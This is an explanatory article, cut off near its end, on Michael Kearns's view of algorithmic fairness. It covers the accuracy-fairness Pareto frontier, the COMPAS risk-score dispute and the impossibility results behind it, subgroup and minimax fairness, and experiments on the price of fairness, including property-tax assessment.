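# Michael Kearns on algorithmic fairness and the accuracy–fairness Pareto frontier

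## What Kearns argues, and why an accurate model can be unfair

Michael Kearns is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on the theory of machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from data. He spent the 1990s at AT&T Bell Laboratories and joined Penn in 2002. According to his homepage, he has also worked for Amazon on fairness and privacy since June 2020. In 2019 he and his Penn colleague Aaron Roth published *The Ethical Algorithm*, a book for general readers on how to build social values such as privacy and fairness into algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole.

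Earlier books had documented the harms and mostly recommended better laws, regulators and watchdogs. In a 2019 talk at the Carnegie Council, Kearns said that he and Roth agreed with those remedies but thought companies could already start repairing the algorithms themselves. Someone must first define "fair" exactly, because a program cannot act on a vague instruction, and then find out how much accuracy the algorithm loses by meeting that definition. Much of what Kearns says about fairness concerns this loss of accuracy.

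### What training does and does not promise

A lender that wants a model to screen loan applications starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains what the lender knew about the applicant and whether that person repaid or defaulted. The engineers then choose an objective, which is the quantity the computer will try to minimize or maximize. In practice this is nearly always the number of wrong predictions, counting both people the model would have refused who repaid and people it would have accepted who defaulted. A search procedure looks through a huge range of possible models for one that makes as few of these mistakes as possible, and the lender applies that model to new applicants.

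Nobody in this process writes a rule about who deserves credit. Kearns told the Carnegie Council audience that the engineers understand every step of the search, but cannot tell whether the finished model rejects creditworthy black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones until they run it and count. He contrasts the model with a hammer. If somebody hits a neighbour's hand with a hammer, that person is plainly to blame, but a trained model's behaviour is far removed from anything its designer decided.

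Kearns concludes from this, and repeats in talk after talk, that we shouldn't expect a trained model to have a property that nobody put into its objective. Suppose one model has a large racial disparity and makes a fraction of a percent fewer mistakes than another model without the disparity. He explained to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, that training will select the first model because the only objective was to reduce mistakes. This can happen without malice. In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, the opening slides of his Penn course, Kearns (2025) tells students that such problems are mostly to be expected from the standard principles of machine learning.

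Kearns distinguished this problem from the more familiar one of biased data in Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), a public conversation with both authors. If police officers stop and search one group more often than another, they will probably find more contraband in that group, and a model trained on their records will rate its members as more likely to carry it. Better records would help with that problem. But a model trained only to minimize error can still make more mistakes on one group than another, even when every recorded outcome is correct, because the training ignores how mistakes are distributed across groups.

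### The admissions example

Kearns gives the example of a college admissions office that knows its past students' high school grades, their scores on the SAT (a standardised test that American colleges use) and whether they succeeded at college. Success can mean anything measurable, such as graduating within five years with a decent average. Most of the students belong to a majority group. A much smaller group did slightly better at college but had generally lower SAT scores. Kearns attributes the lower scores to money, because majority families can pay for preparation courses and repeated attempts at the test, while families in the smaller group cannot.

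Within each group, a straight line on a chart of grades and test scores almost perfectly separates the students who succeed from those who fail. But the college trains one model on everyone. Because the majority supplies nearly all the data, the line with the fewest total mistakes is roughly the majority's line, and it rejects every qualified applicant from the smaller group.

In an invented example, a college must apply a single test-score cutoff to all 440 applicants. The majority has 400 applicants, 100 each at scores of 1000, 1100, 1200 and 1300, and those at 1200 or above would succeed. The minority has 40 applicants, 10 each at 800, 900, 1000 and 1100, and those at 1000 or above would succeed. Half of each group is therefore qualified, but a minority applicant scores 200 points lower than an equally able majority applicant.

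| Shared cutoff (invented data) | Mistakes, majority + minority | Error | False rejection rate, majority | False rejection rate, minority | Unfairness (gap, in points) | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 200 + 0 | 45.5% | 0% | 0% | 0 | Yes |
| 1100 | 100 + 10 | 25.0% | 0% | 50% | 50 | Yes |
| 1200 | 0 + 20 | 4.5% | 0% | 100% | 100 | Yes |
| 1300 | 100 + 20 | 27.3% | 50% | 100% | 50 | No, 1100 dominates it |

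Error is the share of all 440 decisions that are wrong, whether the college rejects someone who would have succeeded or admits someone who would not. A cutoff of 1200 minimizes this error. The college then judges every majority applicant correctly, but makes 20 mistakes by rejecting all 20 qualified minority applicants. An administrator who saw only the overall accuracy of 95.5% would probably be pleased.

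Lowering the cutoff to 1100 would admit 10 of those 20 people, along with 100 majority applicants who would go on to fail. This would remove 10 mistakes but add 100, so 1200 still gives the fewest mistakes. The reason is that the minority is smaller. If it also numbered 400, with 100 people at each of its scores, cutoffs of 1000, 1100 and 1200 would each produce 200 mistakes, and minimising error would give no reason to prefer the majority's cutoff.

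Kearns and Roth, in *Ethical Algorithm Design*, a 2020 summary of their book, make the point in general terms: minorities by definition contribute less to overall error, so when one model cannot fit two groups at once, training will fit it to the larger one. They add that hiding group membership from the model, which sounds like a safeguard, can make matters worse by forcing a single rule onto groups that differ. (Separate cutoffs of 1200 and 1000 would make no mistakes at all in the invented data, though many laws forbid a decision rule that looks at race.)

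Before correcting the model, someone has to decide which group to protect and from what harm. Kearns usually takes the harm to be false rejection. A group's false rejection rate is the share of its qualified applicants whom the college turns down, and he measures unfairness as the gap between the two groups' rates. A small gap doesn't guarantee that any particular applicant is treated fairly. Kearns said in Penn Engineering's *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2024) that most people would probably consider such definitions necessary but not sufficient.

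Under a fairness constraint, the college chooses the model with the smallest error among those whose gap is within a set limit, say 5 points. Kearns calls this limit a knob, because the college can set it anywhere from complete equality to no restriction. With the invented data, a limit of 100 points leaves the cutoff at 1200, and a limit of 50 lowers it to 1100. Any limit below 50 lowers it to 1000, where the college admits every qualified applicant and also all 200 majority applicants who will fail.

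Minimising error still matters once the constraint is in place. A college that rejected everybody would also have a gap of zero, since it would turn down 100% of the qualified people in both groups, but it would be wrong about half of all applicants.

The cutoff of 1300 leaves the same 50-point gap as 1100 and makes more mistakes, so 1100 dominates it. One model dominates another when it has less error or less unfairness and is no worse on the other measure. The cutoff of 1000 likewise dominates rejecting everybody. The models that no other available model dominates, here the cutoffs of 1000, 1100 and 1200, make up the Pareto frontier, a term from economics. Current research uses the same definition. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, describe it as the set of models that nobody can improve in fairness or accuracy without worsening the other.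 Kearns often says "Pareto curve", since the separate points begin to trace a curve with more data and more flexible models.

How much accuracy is lost by narrowing the gap between groups depends on the data. The book's version of the example, retold in a University of Washington course, has 24 applicants, divided into Circles and Squares. The most accurate SAT cutoff gets 17 of the 24 right, but it rejects one of the nine Circles who would succeed and all five such Squares. CSE 163's *Tradeoff Between Accuracy and Fairness*, an earlier version of the same lesson, works through a lower cutoff that rejects three of the five Squares and gets 16 right. That one additional mistake adds about 4 percentage points of error and cuts the gap in false rejection rates from 89 points to 49. In the invented data, halving the gap adds about 20 percentage points of error.

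Models trained on data from real students show a milder disparity of the same kind. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* describes models that predict whether people who attended a four-year university would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. According to Inside Higher Ed, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black students and 21% of Hispanic students, against 12% of white and 6% of Asian students. The cause is not clear from these figures. It could be the size of the groups, test scores that mean different things in different groups, or something else about the data.

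### The argument in three claims

Kearns's larger argument consists of three claims, and the invented example is enough to show what each one means.

Reasonable definitions of fairness conflict with one another. Judged by false rejections, the cutoff of 1000 is perfectly fair, because the college turns away nobody who is qualified. But it admits every majority applicant, including the unqualified ones, and only the qualified half of the minority. Somebody who thinks fairness means equal admission rates, or an equal chance of admission for unqualified applicants, would find this deeply unfair. Kearns says mathematicians have proved that, except in special cases, no model can satisfy certain sensible definitions of fairness at once. Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, a policy paper by Kearns and Roth, gives an example from banking, where equalising the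 rate at which a bank lends to different groups will generally conflict with equalising the rate at which it refuses creditworthy people.

Fairness generally costs accuracy. In an interview with Daniel Akst, Kearns called this a tautology: if the most accurate model discriminates, then getting rid of the discrimination means using a less accurate one. The reasoning fits on one line. Write H for the set of available models, err(h) for the error of a model h, U(h) for its unfairness and γ for the limit on unfairness. Then

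min { err(h) : h in H, U(h) ≤ γ } ≥ min { err(h) : h in H }

because the left side searches through only some of the models that the right side searches through. The two sides are equal when a model with the lowest possible error happens to meet the limit already, which is why the claim needs the word "generally".

The inequality is hard to dispute, but it shows only that a fairness constraint can't improve accuracy. The resulting loss of accuracy could be trivial or ruinous. The inequality also assumes that the data, the set of models and what counts as a mistake stay fixed. Roth pointed out at the Brookings event that in many practical cases better data would improve both fairness and accuracy.

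Society has to choose among the undominated models. A computer scientist can work out the frontier and rule out 1300 for the college, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether 1200 or 1000 is better. "This is where science has to stop and policy has to start," Kearns said at the Carnegie Council. Some people dislike putting a number on fairness. In a passage quoted in the University of Washington lesson, Kearns and Roth reply that there is "simply no escaping the Pareto frontier", even for a person making decisions without a computer. Either the decisions are dominated, so they could be made more accurate or fairer without worsening the other, or they lie on the frontier and imply some weighting of error against unfairness.

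In the invented data, each step down from 1200 adds about 20 percentage points of error and closes 50 points of the gap, or roughly 0.4 points of error per point of the gap closed. A college that stays at 1200 is acting as though its weighting of fairness were no higher than that, even if nobody on the admissions committee has thought about it in those terms.

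## Why definitions of fairness conflict with one another

Kearns's claim that reasonable definitions of fairness conflict rests on proofs that came out of a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Some American courts use the score when deciding, for example, whether to release a defendant before trial. The defendant answers a questionnaire, and software turns the answers into a score from 1 (least likely to reoffend) to 10. The argument began in May 2016, when reporters at the non-profit news organisation ProPublica concluded in *Machine Bias* that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied, using the same data, that the score treated the races equally.

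### What ProPublica and Northpointe measured

The reporters obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and looked up whether police arrested each of them for a new offence within two years. They counted any score of 5 or above as a prediction of reoffending. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates:

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
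|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Error | 36% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom the score did not flag. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend. The harm in the college example was a false rejection, but here it is a high score for someone who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate measures it.

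COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants almost equally often, but in different ways. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score, while white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have a low one. ProPublica called this bias. Northpointe pointed out that the positive predictive value (PPV) was about the same for both races, since roughly six in ten high-scoring defendants in each group reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected ProPublica's conclusion, arguing that it rested on faulty statistics. They preferred to test for calibration, which COMPAS also roughly satisfies and which requires people with the same score to reoffend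 at the same rate regardless of race.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the PPV but hardly affects the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend. So the correction doesn't remove the disparity that ProPublica reported.

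### Why the score could not satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed that simple counting connects the two sets of figures. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend and (1 − p)N do not. Write FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN reoffenders. These make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives

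FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the second and third factors are equal. Any difference in base rates then has to show up in the false positive rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2:

| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
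| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (one for every four correct flags) | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

If a court required equal false positive rates, the groups would have to differ on another measure. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8 raises its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders the score misses, to 80%, compared with 20% for group B. Alternatively, both groups could have false positive and false negative rates of 20%. Then only half of the flagged people in group B would reoffend, compared with 80% in group A, and a judge would have good reason to interpret the same flag differently depending on the group.

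The identity accounts for much of the COMPAS gap. If the score had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would be about 27%, still far below the 45% rate for Black defendants.

Chouldechova also calculated how a gap in false positive rates would affect sentencing. If a high score adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of Black and white defendants who would not reoffend differ by that amount multiplied by the gap. With ProPublica's figures, if a high score added a year, these Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

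In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do not reoffend.

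The reason these conditions clash takes only a few lines. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The same x and y must satisfy this equation for both groups. With a base rate of 50%, x must equal 1 − y, and with a base rate of 20%, x must equal a quarter of 1 − y. Both conditions hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, so every reoffender must score 100% and everyone else must score zero.

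The two exceptions are therefore perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a court can satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, although a judge could not use that score to tell who is riskier. (Chouldechova's identity for yes-or-no flags allows a slightly broader exception than perfect prediction, since a tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in both groups even if it misses some reoffenders.) Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. COMPAS's predictions are not close to perfect. Raghavan (2024) reports in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that, by Northpointe's own analysis, COMPAS ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender only about 70% of the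 time.

The proof applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk by intuition faces the same conflict. Better engineering won't remove it unless prediction becomes perfect. But whether two groups have different base rates is an empirical question, and for COMPAS the base rate is measured by arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. Kearns added, in the Artificial Intelligence podcast's *Transcript for Michael Kearns*, that a group may really reoffend more often because its members received fewer resources earlier in life, which would be an injustice that predates the score.

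Another way to resolve the conflict is to argue that one of the definitions has nothing to do with fairness, and Raghavan surveys several such attempts. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that gaps in error rates are morally irrelevant, because they can arise even when an algorithm makes the best predictions the information allows and group membership has no influence on them. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object that error rates depend on people whose scores are nowhere near the cutoff. Suppose police in the invented example arrest 500 more members of group A, none of whom would reoffend and none of whom the score flags. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20% to 10%, though the 100 people wrongly flagged are no better off.

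The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes the opposite view. She argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe, whereas fairness concerns how the judge treats people. The policing example shows that a false positive rate is a poor measure when read alone, but not that a gap of 45% to 23% is harmless.

### Fairness to each group and unfairness to their combinations

The other conflicts that Kearns stresses depend on the data. A model can sometimes satisfy two definitions at once, but satisfying one does not guarantee the other. For instance, he warned his Carnegie Council audience that making a lending model fair by race could increase its discrimination by gender.

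Checking race and gender separately isn't enough either. In Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, the problem gets its name from the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a population of blue and green men and women, in which neither colour nor gender has any connection with the outcome. A model flags every blue man and every green woman, and nobody else. Its false positive rates are:

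| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Blue and green together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every blue man who would have done nothing wrong gets flagged, and no blue woman does. An auditor who compares blue people with green people, and then men with women, will still find no disparity.

This also happens with real data. In the 2018 study, Kearns and colleagues trained models on four datasets, covering crime in American communities, bar exams, school performance and income. Even models that equalised false positive rates for each protected attribute often treated people with some combinations of attributes very differently. The researchers could usually reduce these differences with a mild loss of accuracy. Fairness for each attribute and fairness for combinations are mathematically compatible, since a model that flags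 people at random treats blue people, men and blue men alike.

Subgroup fairness extends the requirement to groups defined by combinations of protected attributes. It can't cover every possible set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of everyone it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the requirement to groups that a reasonably simple rule can pick out from those attributes. That still leaves a huge number of groups, since 18 yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 full combinations. The researchers proved that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods can often do it in practice.

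Their definition also gives less weight to small groups. It multiplies the gap between a subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of the population who belong to that subgroup and would not do the predicted thing. A subgroup that makes up one person in a thousand therefore cannot have a measured unfairness above 0.001, however large the gap in false positive rates.

### What group fairness offers an individual

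Dividing people into smaller and smaller subgroups eventually produces groups of one. The usual definitions of fairness would probably not satisfy most individuals who are wrongly refused a loan. Under those definitions, Kearns told the Artificial Intelligence podcast, "your compensation is the knowledge" that the lender wrongly refuses people in other groups just as often.

Group fairness can even encourage arbitrary treatment. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in one group and none in another. It could equalize the false rejection rates by randomly refusing 10% of creditworthy applicants in the second group, but then two people with identical applications could get different answers.

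Individual fairness rules this out by requiring similar treatment for similar people. A related version forbids favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. It is hard to know who is similar, though. In the admissions example, a minority applicant with a score of 1000 is as able as a majority applicant with 1200, but a college that compared their scores would think them quite different. In *Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, his slides for a Federal Reserve event, Kearns (2021) says that individual fairness has not been used in practice because it requires strong assumptions. Group fairness needs no such assumptions, which explains much of its popularity. Individual fairness is easier to apply when a system makes many predictions about each person, as with product recommendations, because engineers can then compare people's error rates.

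### Equality that makes people worse off

The lender's lottery also harms the second group without helping anyone in the first. Diana, Gill, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2020) object to equal error rates for this reason in *Minimax Group Fairness*. They give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families concerned may be disadvantaged, so raising one group's error to match another's can't be defended as taking from the privileged.

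They propose choosing the model whose worst group error is as small as possible:

min over h in H of [ max over groups k of err_k(h) ]

Here err_k(h) is the error of model h on group k. The minimax model may have different errors on different groups, but no group has a higher error than it would under any model in H that equalises the groups' errors. If a model in H is wrong about 38% of every group, the minimax model is wrong about at most 38% of each group, because its worst group error is the smallest possible in H.

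How much this conflict matters depends on the data, and there is none if the minimax model already has equal errors across groups. On COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex, Diana and colleagues' minimax model had group errors ranging from 29.5% to about 32.5%. Their equal-error model had an error of 38% to 39% on every group, so equalizing errors made every group worse off, including the one with the highest error under the minimax model. These are training errors for one simple type of model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

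This complicates Kearns's frontier. If unfairness means the gap between groups' errors, the minimax model doesn't dominate the equal-error model, because its gap is about three points larger. A model that is worse for every group could therefore sit on the Pareto frontier. It would drop off if unfairness meant the worst group's error instead. (Minimising the worst false positive rate alone would not work, since a model that flags nobody achieves zero.)

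### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proved that no finite list of fairness criteria can guarantee fairness, defined as the two groups' data having identical distributions. A regulator who responded to these conflicts by requiring models to meet as many criteria as possible from a long list would therefore not guarantee fairness in this sense.

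In Smola and Smola's framework, a criterion compares the average of some quantity in two groups. Suppose everyone in one group earns $50,000, while half of the other group earns $30,000 and half earns $70,000. The average incomes match, but a lender with a cutoff of $60,000 would accept nobody from the first group and half of the second. More generally, Smola and Smola treat the difference between the groups' data as a vector, and each criterion as a measurement of that vector in one direction. If every measurement on a list of criteria is zero, the vector is at right angles to all of those directions. But unless the groups' data are identical, the vector itself is not zero, and a criterion in its direction would show a difference.

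This holds even when base rates are equal, where the earlier impossibility theorems don't apply. It is also a weaker result, because Smola and Smola proved only that meeting a list of criteria may leave some other disparity undetected, whereas both Chouldechova and Kleinberg's team proved that certain criteria can't hold together. Smola and Smola recover the older incompatibilities by extending the list to infinitely many criteria.

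They also quantify the conflict when base rates differ. For a yes-or-no prediction, they subtract the share of non-reoffenders flagged in one group from the share of reoffenders flagged in that group, then multiply the result by the difference in base rates. The gap between the groups' overall flagging rates, plus the larger of the gaps in their true and false positive rates, must be at least this product. In the invented example, the model flags 80% of group B's reoffenders and 5% of its non-reoffenders, a difference of 75 points, and the base rates differ by 30 points. The two gaps must therefore total at least 22.5 points for any model that predicts this well for group B. In the example's model, they total 45 points.

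The theorem on checklists is less alarming in practice than it may sound. Any difference between the groups' data counts as a disparity, so nobody may have reason to care about a disparity that no listed criterion detects. It may also be tiny. On the COMPAS data, Smola and Smola found that the difference remaining after the two most informative criteria was too small to measure.

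## How the frontier is computed, and when fairness need not cost accuracy

Once someone has chosen a definition of unfairness, engineers can measure how much accuracy they give up to reduce it. They train many models that strike different balances between error and unfairness, then discard any model if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining models approximate the Pareto frontier.

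### Limits and penalties

Engineers can produce these models in two ways. One is to apply a fairness constraint and repeat the search for many values of the limit γ. The other way is to set no limit but charge for unfairness:

min { err(h) + λ × U(h) : h in H }

Here λ is how many points of error the engineers will accept to remove one point of unfairness. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it pushes the search towards fairer models.

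The two methods can give different answers. In the invented admissions example, the college chooses the cutoff of 1100 if it limits the gap in false rejection rates to 50 points. No penalty makes 1100 the only best choice. The cutoff of 1200 has the lowest total when λ is below about 0.41, and 1000 has the lowest when λ is higher. At the threshold, all three cutoffs tie because they lie on a straight line when plotted by error and gap. If 1100 produced slightly more mistakes, it would still be undominated, but no value of λ would select it.

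This problem disappears and both methods trace the same curve when the measures of error and unfairness are convex, which means that a blend of two models never scores worse than the average of their scores.

Each new value of γ or λ normally requires training another model, which takes a lot of computation if the model is large. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give the example of a company that has to meet stricter guidelines a few months after launching a language model. Their method trains once and then adjusts the balance by moving each group's cutoff. They defined unfairness as the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions, and in their experiments the method did about as well as retraining for every setting. However, it works only if each person's group is known.

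### The price of fairness on six datasets

In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari et al., 2017), Kearns and seven co-authors used penalties to trace frontiers on real data. They defined error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

Their penalties compare pairs of people, one from each group, whose actual outcomes were similar. The individual penalty squares the difference between the two predictions in each pair, then averages the squares. The group penalty averages the differences first and then squares the result, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a lender's model scores a man 10 points above a woman who repaid just as reliably, and in another such pair scores the woman 10 points above the man. The individual penalty is (10² + 10²)/2 = 100, while the group penalty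 is zero.

The cost of reducing individual unfairness varied a good deal across the six datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Groups | Error added as individual unfairness falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Gender | Fairly constant rate |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | A community's rate of violent crime | Race | Fairly constant rate |
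| COMPAS | 3,373 | Violent reoffending within two years | Race | Almost none at first, then steep |
| Default | 30,000 | Default on credit card payments | Gender | Almost none at first, then steep |
| Law School | 27,478 | Passing the bar exam | Gender | Fairly constant rate |
| Sentencing | 5,969 | Length of a prison sentence | Gender | Fairly constant rate |

Unfairness has a different scale in each dataset, so Berk and colleagues define a ratio that makes the costs comparable. Let h* be the model with the least error and α the share of its unfairness that a new model may keep. The price of fairness is

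PoF(α) = min { err(h) : h in H, U(h) ≤ α × U(h*) } / err(h*)

A price of 1 means that the extra fairness adds no error, and a price of 1.2 means 20% more error. In the admissions example, halving the gap has a price of 5.5, since error rises from 4.5% to 25%, and removing it has a price of 10.

The price of fairness rose only mildly on the COMPAS and Sentencing data as the limit tightened, but climbed steadily on Communities and Crime and on Law School. It was usually higher for individual fairness than for group fairness. On the Default data, though, the price of group fairness rose substantially, while that of individual fairness was much more stable. Berk and colleagues warn against expecting any general rule.

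A low price of fairness may only mean that the records barely help to predict the outcome. A model that gives everybody the same prediction has no unfairness under any of these penalties, so the price can never exceed the error of the best such model divided by the error of h*. If the records barely help, that ratio is close to 1 because h* is only slightly more accurate than the constant model. This may partly explain the low price on COMPAS, where prediction is not very good even without a fairness penalty.

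### A learner and an auditor

Preventing fairness gerrymandering means limiting unfairness across a huge number of overlapping subgroups, which makes the limit harder to enforce. In 2018 experiments on four datasets, Kearns and colleagues handled this by treating training as a game between two programs.

In each round, the learner picks a model that balances error against unfairness to the subgroups on a list. The auditor then searches for the subgroup that the learner's models so far, taken together, treat most unfairly, and adds it to the list. If both programs searched perfectly, the game would approach the lowest error possible under the chosen γ.

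In practice neither search is perfect. On the law school data the game settled within thousands of rounds, but on the income data it was still fluctuating after about 180,000. Kearns and colleagues therefore collected the error and unfairness from every round and every value of γ, and kept the undominated pairs.

On the Communities and Crime data, where the task was to predict whether a community has a high rate of violent crime, unfairness fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. The unfairness measure multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so for a subgroup with a tenth of the population, the change would shrink a gap of 26 percentage points to less than 5.

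The price of fairness here is about 1.3 when four-fifths of the unfairness is removed. Kearns and colleagues call this a minimal increase in error, although it means a third more mistakes. The fairer model is still much better than always guessing the more common answer, which would be wrong for 30% of communities. Further reductions in unfairness add more error. On the school performance data, by contrast, removing all the measured unfairness added only about 2 points of error.

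Because the auditor can miss an unfairly treated subgroup, Kearns and colleagues also ran an exhaustive check on the crime data, using 400 subgroups defined by two racial attributes. The largest unfairness fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 over about 1,300 rounds, so the auditor's imperfect search seems to have been good enough in that case.

The learner's search was less reliable. A simpler method, which controlled unfairness only for each attribute separately, produced a few models that slightly dominated points on the subgroup frontier. That would be impossible if the frontier were exact. A computed frontier contains the best models found so far, and better ones may exist.

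### Frontiers estimated from limited data

For the 2018 results, Kearns and colleagues measured error and unfairness in-sample, on the same records they used for training. A model can fit chance patterns in those records that won't recur in new people, so its error and unfairness may both be worse in use. Berk and colleagues guarded against this with cross-validation. They divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

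Even careful testing doesn't guarantee that a lender gets the balance it chose. Fallah and colleagues study a planner who decides how much weight to give each of two groups' errors, then fits a single linear model to a limited sample. The fitted model misses the intended point on the frontier, and the extra error is split unevenly between the groups. One group can end up with less error than the planner intended, but only if the other ends up with more. In their main case, with large enough samples, each group has nearly an even chance of being the one that gains.

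In a simulation with 30 people from each group and 15 input variables, the group with more varied characteristics had the larger average increase in error. In another simulation, planners who wanted to favour one group heavily got a more moderate balance than they had asked for. These effects matter most when one group is small or very different from the other, and people often worry about fairness in those cases.

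Fallah and colleagues bound the error at any point on the estimated frontier. The bound shrinks roughly with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. They also find that a planner who knows little about the groups' characteristics should sample the groups more evenly the more the groups differ, even if the planner gives one group more weight.

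### When the loss of accuracy is a tautology

The tautology Kearns put to Akst holds only if the most accurate model is discriminatory, and only while the data, the inputs the model may use, the class of models and the measure of error stay the same.

A fairness limit reduces accuracy only if every model with the lowest error breaks that limit. If the college's minority had been as large as its majority, with everything else unchanged, cutoffs of 1000, 1100 and 1200 would have tied for the fewest mistakes. The college could then have chosen 1000, which has no gap, without losing accuracy.

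Changing the inputs can have a much larger effect. If the college may use group membership, separate cutoffs of 1200 and 1000 remove both the mistakes and the gap. This pair of cutoffs dominates every shared cutoff, so the frontier shrinks to a single point. Kearns used a similar example in his 2019 Carnegie Council talk and said separate models would be fairer and more accurate for both populations.

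On real data, however, Berk and colleagues found that using separate models for each group instead of a single model barely improved the frontier on almost all the datasets. In theory, separate models should never do worse, because engineers could always choose the same model for both groups. But each separate model learns from fewer records and is more likely to fit chance patterns in them, so an apparent advantage in training can disappear when the models are applied to new people.

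The exceptions were the Law School data, where separate models markedly lowered the price of group fairness, and the Adult data, where they raised the price of individual fairness. Berk and colleagues tested only linear and logistic regression, which they admit predict poorly on some of these datasets. The invented college example is also unusually simple, since the groups differ only by a fixed 200 points in what a score means.

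### Better inputs and property tax

American property taxes pose the largest challenge to the idea that fairness reduces accuracy. County officials estimate what each home would sell for and tax the owner in proportion to that estimate. They tend to overestimate the value of cheap homes and underestimate the value of expensive ones. This makes the tax what economists call regressive, because owners of cheap homes pay tax on a larger share of what their homes are worth.

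Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, measure unfairness by regressivity and error by the average percentage difference between a home's assessment and its sale price. They used 26 million sales from 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties.

Poor information can make a model's property valuations both inaccurate and regressive. Suppose two houses look identical in a county's records, but one sells for $100,000 and the other for $300,000 because it is in a more desirable neighbourhood. A model using only those records might value both at $200,000. The owner of the cheaper house would then pay tax on twice its value, and the other owner on two-thirds of theirs. Adding neighbourhood data to the model could lower the first estimate and raise the second, which would reduce both error and regressivity.

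To see how often this happens, Smith and colleagues trained two models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three characteristics of a property, such as its size and year built, and the other added between one and twelve more. They tested both on the most recent year's sales. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of those, which is why they report that the gains coincide over 99% of the time. In the other 1,151 counties, at least one of the two measures did not change significantly.

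A model with three inputs is easy to improve on, so they ran a second experiment that started from the counties' actual assessments. They added public Census data about each neighbourhood in 1,619 counties, all in states that don't cap annual increases in assessments. Accuracy and fairness changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these (96%), while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened.

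Neither experiment contradicts the tautology, because both change the inputs. Write H for the models that can use the old inputs and H′ for the models that can use the old and new ones. Every model in H is also in H′, since a model can ignore an input, so for any limit γ

min { err(h) : h in H′, U(h) ≤ γ } ≤ min { err(h) : h in H, U(h) ≤ γ }

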